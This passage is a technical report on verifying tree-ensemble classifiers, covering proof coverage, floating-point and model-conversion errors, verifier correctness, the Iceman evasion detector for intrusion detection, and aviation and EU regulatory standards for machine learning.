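The boxes must also allow for sensor error. If sensors can be off by 0.02, the true situation has to lie within 0.03 of a test sample to guarantee that the reading falls in that sample's box. The covered share then falls to 3,000 × 0.06⁶ / 4, or 0.0035%. If sensors can be off by the full 0.05, the proofs cover only the 3,000 exact test samples, which a new driving situation will almost never match.

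Volume can be a misleading measure of coverage, because real traffic may cluster in a small part of the domain. An engineer could record new situations in service and count how many fall inside verified boxes. This gives a better estimate, but it is statistical and has all the difficulties of measuring rare events.

With six features, a verifier can cover the whole domain. Filling it takes 10⁴ × 20², or 4 million, boxes of this size. VoTE's refinement algorithm checked 3,000 boxes in about a second for a boosted ensemble of 25 trees of depth 10. If the other boxes are about as hard to check, all 4 million would take about 22 minutes.

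A proof that the model is correct would need the correct class for every box of inputs, which nobody has supplied. The simulator gives the correct class at one point, but it may differ elsewhere in the same box. VoTE could prove that the model's class is constant across a box, but not that the class is right. For digit images, even checking that every box has a constant class is infeasible, because there would be more than 10¹⁵⁰⁰ boxes three grey levels wide.

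Requirements that apply to a large region, such as those for the aircraft advisories, leave no gaps between boxes, but they can be written only where an expert can say in advance what the right answers are.

The system could also run the verifier during operation. Suppose sensor errors are at most 0.02 and the verifier proves that the class is the same everywhere within 0.02 of the current reading. The true values lie in that region, so the model would have given the same class without the sensor error. The system can check every reading this way, not just those near test samples, but the check doesn't show that the decision is right. On the boosted ensemble above, a check took about a third of a millisecond on average. Some inputs take far longer, so the system would need a time limit and a safe response when the verifier exceeds it. Large-spread ensembles suit this use because their worst-case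 verification time grows only in proportion to their size.

### Whether the deployed program matches the verified model

Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately. A 32-bit floating-point number has about 7 significant digits and a 64-bit one about 16. The closest 32-bit number to 0.45 is about 0.44999999, and the closest 64-bit number is about 0.45000000000000001.

Suppose the three-tree alarm stores its thresholds as 32-bit numbers and its readings as 64-bit numbers. At (0.45, 0.80), the stored value of x1 is slightly above tree A's threshold, so tree A gives −2 instead of +1. The sum drops from +1 to −2, and the alarm stays silent at an input where the verified model gives an alert.

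The order of the additions can also change the decision. Suppose an input reaches three leaves with the values +0.3, −0.1 and −0.2, and an alert requires a sum above 0. In 32-bit arithmetic,

- (−0.1 − 0.2) + 0.3 gives exactly 0, so there is no alert.
- (0.3 − 0.2) − 0.1 gives about 0.000000007, so there is an alert.

A program that adds up the trees on several processor cores might even use a different order each time it runs.

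VoTE uses the same numerical precision and order of operations as the training libraries, which protects the proof from rounding differences only if the deployed system runs the same calculation. An aircraft's computer would probably run a separate program written for it. The engineer would then have to make VoTE's arithmetic match that program, or verify the property with a margin larger than the possible rounding error.

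The compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions, can also introduce differences. Urban and Miné explain that under the aviation software standard DO-178C, a proof about source code doesn't count for the compiled program unless the compilation process is certified too. CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a proof that the compiled program behaves like the source code, provided the source code has no undefined behaviour, such as reading beyond the end of an array. Avionics developers check this condition separately with Astrée, a tool that proves such errors are absent.

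### Checking model conversion

A verifier often can't read the file in which a library saves its model, so a conversion program has to translate it. When Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani compared VoTE with Silva, they checked the conversion by translating each model to VoTE's format and back again. If F is the original model and conv is the conversion, the check is that

F = conv⁻¹(conv(F)).

This finds any information that the conversion loses. For example, if the conversion rounded the threshold 0.45 to 32 bits, the model that was converted back would contain 0.44999999.

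A round trip can miss an error that the return conversion undoes. If the first program swaps the left and right branches of every tree and the second swaps them back, the check passes, but VoTE has verified the wrong model. The check also can't show that XGBoost and VoTE interpret the same numbers the same way. XGBoost sends a value equal to the threshold to the right, while the scikit-learn library sends it to the left. If VoTE used scikit-learn's rule on an XGBoost model, it could compute the wrong class for that value even with a perfect copy of the threshold.

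Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found a difference of this kind. VoTE's leaves contained 64-bit floating-point numbers, while Silva's contained 32-bit integers that Silva normalized during its analysis. Suppose one leaf has the values (30, 10) for two classes and another has (0, 1). The raw values sum to (30, 11), so class 1 wins. After normalization, the leaves are (0.75, 0.25) and (0, 1), which sum to (0.75, 1.25), so class 2 wins. After adding the normalization step to VoTE's input, they found no further discrepancies in any model.

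An engineer can catch errors that a round trip misses by running the original and converted models on the same inputs, including values exactly equal to the thresholds, and comparing the outputs. The engineer also has to record which model file and verifier version produced each proof, because a retrained model needs a new proof.

### Whether the verifier is correct

Verifiers are programs and can contain errors, and the proofs that they are sound can also be wrong. For example, the published soundness proof for VoTE's bounds relied on a property that softmax doesn't have.

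A mistaken proof is harder to detect than a false counterexample because it provides no input to run through the model. One safeguard is to compare the results of two independently written verifiers. On the same digit models, VoTE and Silva reported the same number of robust images wherever they solved the same number of images. This is good evidence against errors in either search. Comparing results for individual images would provide stronger evidence, because equal totals can hide disagreements. Neither comparison can reveal a mistake that both tools share.

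Aviation developers also use tool qualification, a process for showing that a tool is reliable enough for a particular job. DO-178C requires it when a tool replaces or reduces a verification activity and nobody checks its output. Under the companion document DO-330, the developer states what the tool must do and tests it against those requirements. A verifier can miss a fault in the model but can't add one to the aircraft, so DO-178C requires less evidence for it than for a tool that generates the aircraft's code. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union's aviation safety agency proposes a similar rule for AI-based tools, which might not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs (EASA, 2026).

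Like SCIP, a tree verifier could record its proof in a form that a simpler program can check. For the alarm at (0.50, 0.50) with ε = 0.10, the record would contain one split, at x1 = 0.45, and an upper bound of −0.5 for each piece. The checker would do the following:

1. Confirm that the two pieces together make up the whole region.
2. In each piece, find the highest reachable leaf in every tree and add up the values.
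3. Confirm that neither sum is above 0.

This checker needs none of the code that decides which tree to split on or divides the work among processors, so it is much shorter and easier to qualify. Proof assistants, which help mathematicians write formal proofs, work on the same principle. Urban and Miné note that a small trusted core checks every proof. The drawback for tree ensembles is that a difficult proof could contain millions of pieces.

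### Using counterexample regions at run time

If verification finds failures that retraining doesn't remove, the system can monitor for the inputs that cause them. *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani) applies this idea to security software that classifies network traffic as an attack or benign. An attacker may try to evade such a detector by slightly changing an attack, for example by sending a few more bytes.

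Their tool, Iceman, first uses VoTE to collect regions where small changes make the model err. VoTE normally stops when it finds a counterexample region. In the modified version, the property checker saves the region and returns "pass", so VoTE keeps searching for the rest. It searches around every training and validation sample that the model classifies correctly. The search took between 33 and 155 minutes per model, but it is only needed once, before deployment.

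In service, Iceman compares each new input with the saved regions, giving more weight to features that matter more to the model's accuracy. It then combines its own verdict with the model's:

| | Iceman sees no manipulation | Iceman suspects manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| **Model predicts an attack** | probable attack, high priority | probable false alarm, low priority |
| **Model predicts benign traffic** | no alert | probable evasion, high priority |

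The researchers tested Iceman on four datasets, two of which contain messages from cars' internal networks. Half the samples in each test set were manipulated. They compared Iceman with OC-Score, which looks for unusual combinations of leaves, and with robustly trained GROOT forests. The table shows how often each method identified the correct class.

| Dataset | Iceman | OC-Score | GROOT |
|---|---|---|---|
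| Denial-of-service attacks | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Internet-connected devices | 98% | 97% | 85% |
| 2010 Hyundai Sonata | 99% | 98% | 88% |
| 2019 Ford | 100% | 56% | 74% |

Iceman was also 5 to 115 times faster than OC-Score. GROOT did badly on the Ford data because it classified 89% of the benign samples as attacks. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani think GROOT's robust training enlarged the attack regions too much.

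The test favoured Iceman in some ways. VoTE produced both the regions and some of the manipulated samples (Veritas produced others), and the manipulations had the same size limit as the regions. The researchers tuned Iceman's detection threshold separately for each dataset, although they did the same for OC-Score. The results don't show how Iceman would perform against an attacker who made larger changes or knew which regions it had saved.

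The published method is also inconsistent. Its formula for the distance between an input and the saved regions adds up the weights of the features inside the saved intervals, so a close match gives a large distance. But according to the text, a small distance indicates manipulation. The formula should probably add up the weights of the features outside the intervals instead. Checking the published code could show which version produced the results.

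In a safety argument, Iceman would count as a detector with a measured error rate. Its verdicts are not proofs, even though a verifier found the regions it uses. Iceman saves the intervals for each feature separately, without recording which belong together. Suppose one region has x1 near 0.3 and x2 near 0.7, and another has x1 near 0.9 and x2 near 0.2. An input with x1 near 0.3 and x2 near 0.2 would match on both features but lie in neither region. The regions also come only from areas around known samples. The method of Sato and colleagues, by contrast, finds boxes that contain every violation of a requirement, so a filter based on them catches every violation.

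### Aviation standards

According to Urban and Miné, DO-178C's supplement DO-333 allows developers to use sound formal methods as evidence for certification. DO-178C requires developers to connect the software's behaviour to documented requirements, which is difficult for a tree ensemble because a training program chooses its thresholds from data. Verifying a property gives the developer one requirement that the model demonstrably meets, but it doesn't explain why any particular threshold is there.

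A new standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 by the US-based SAE International and ED-324 by its European partner EUROCAE, should fill part of this gap. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened a draft for public comment in August 2025. Slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), issued in June 2026, still listed the standard as under development, but the report covers the previous year, so the standard may have been published since.

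EASA has guidance and proposed rules, but no final rules specific to AI. In its guidance, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely within its declared operational domain, including robustness testing and a clear link to the safety assessment. It published the second issue of its AI Concept Paper in March 2024. EASA (2026) proposed a third issue, which extends the guidance to more kinds of AI and more autonomous systems. It accepted comments on the proposal until 12 August 2026.

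The proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, date from November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period closed in March, EASA had not published its responses as of September, and a second proposal will follow.

EASA is open to formal proofs. EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concludes that formal methods can assess a model's stability and robustness for some of the Concept Paper's main objectives. The project focused on neural networks and didn't recommend a particular tool. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* adds that there are no regulatory guidelines yet on which tools and methods to use for such objectives. A developer who wants to rely on VoTE would therefore need the regulator's agreement in each case.

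### Road vehicles, robustness standards and the EU AI Act

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in December 2024, covers the whole life of an AI component in a road vehicle, from deriving its safety requirements to collecting evidence for an argument that the vehicle is safe. A robustness proof could be part of that evidence, but the specification doesn't require one.

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is closer to the subject because it describes how to use formal methods to assess robustness. Its title and scope are limited to neural networks, but developers of tree ensembles can borrow its approach.

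Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and must be protected against attacks such as inputs designed to fool the model. The article sets no numerical limits and doesn't require proofs. A proof for a justified ε would be strong evidence of robustness, but it would not show that the system is accurate enough or protected against other kinds of attack.

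These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed changes to simplify the Act's implementation. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the adopted law moves the dates to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

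Aircraft are a special case because Article 15 of the Act affects them through aviation rules. Article 108 makes this link by amending the EU's basic aviation law, and NPA 2025-07 is EASA's proposal for the rules.

### Certified products

The published studies of VoTE, Silva, VeriGB and Veritas don't describe any certified product that relies on a verified tree ensemble, though a manufacturer could have one without publishing the details. The studies use public datasets, simulated data and, for the aircraft advisories, an early prototype. Industry has at least some interest, since Törnblom worked at the aircraft maker Saab when he and Nadjm-Tehrani developed VoTE.

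EASA already applies its first two concept papers to certification projects for other AI systems through special conditions, which are requirements for products that the existing rules don't adequately cover. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* cites the agency's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, as saying that an AI-based traffic detection system could be certified early in 2026. The article doesn't mention tree ensembles. If that system has since been certified, it would be a precedent for certifying machine learning in aircraft, but not for accepting a tree verifier's proof as evidence.
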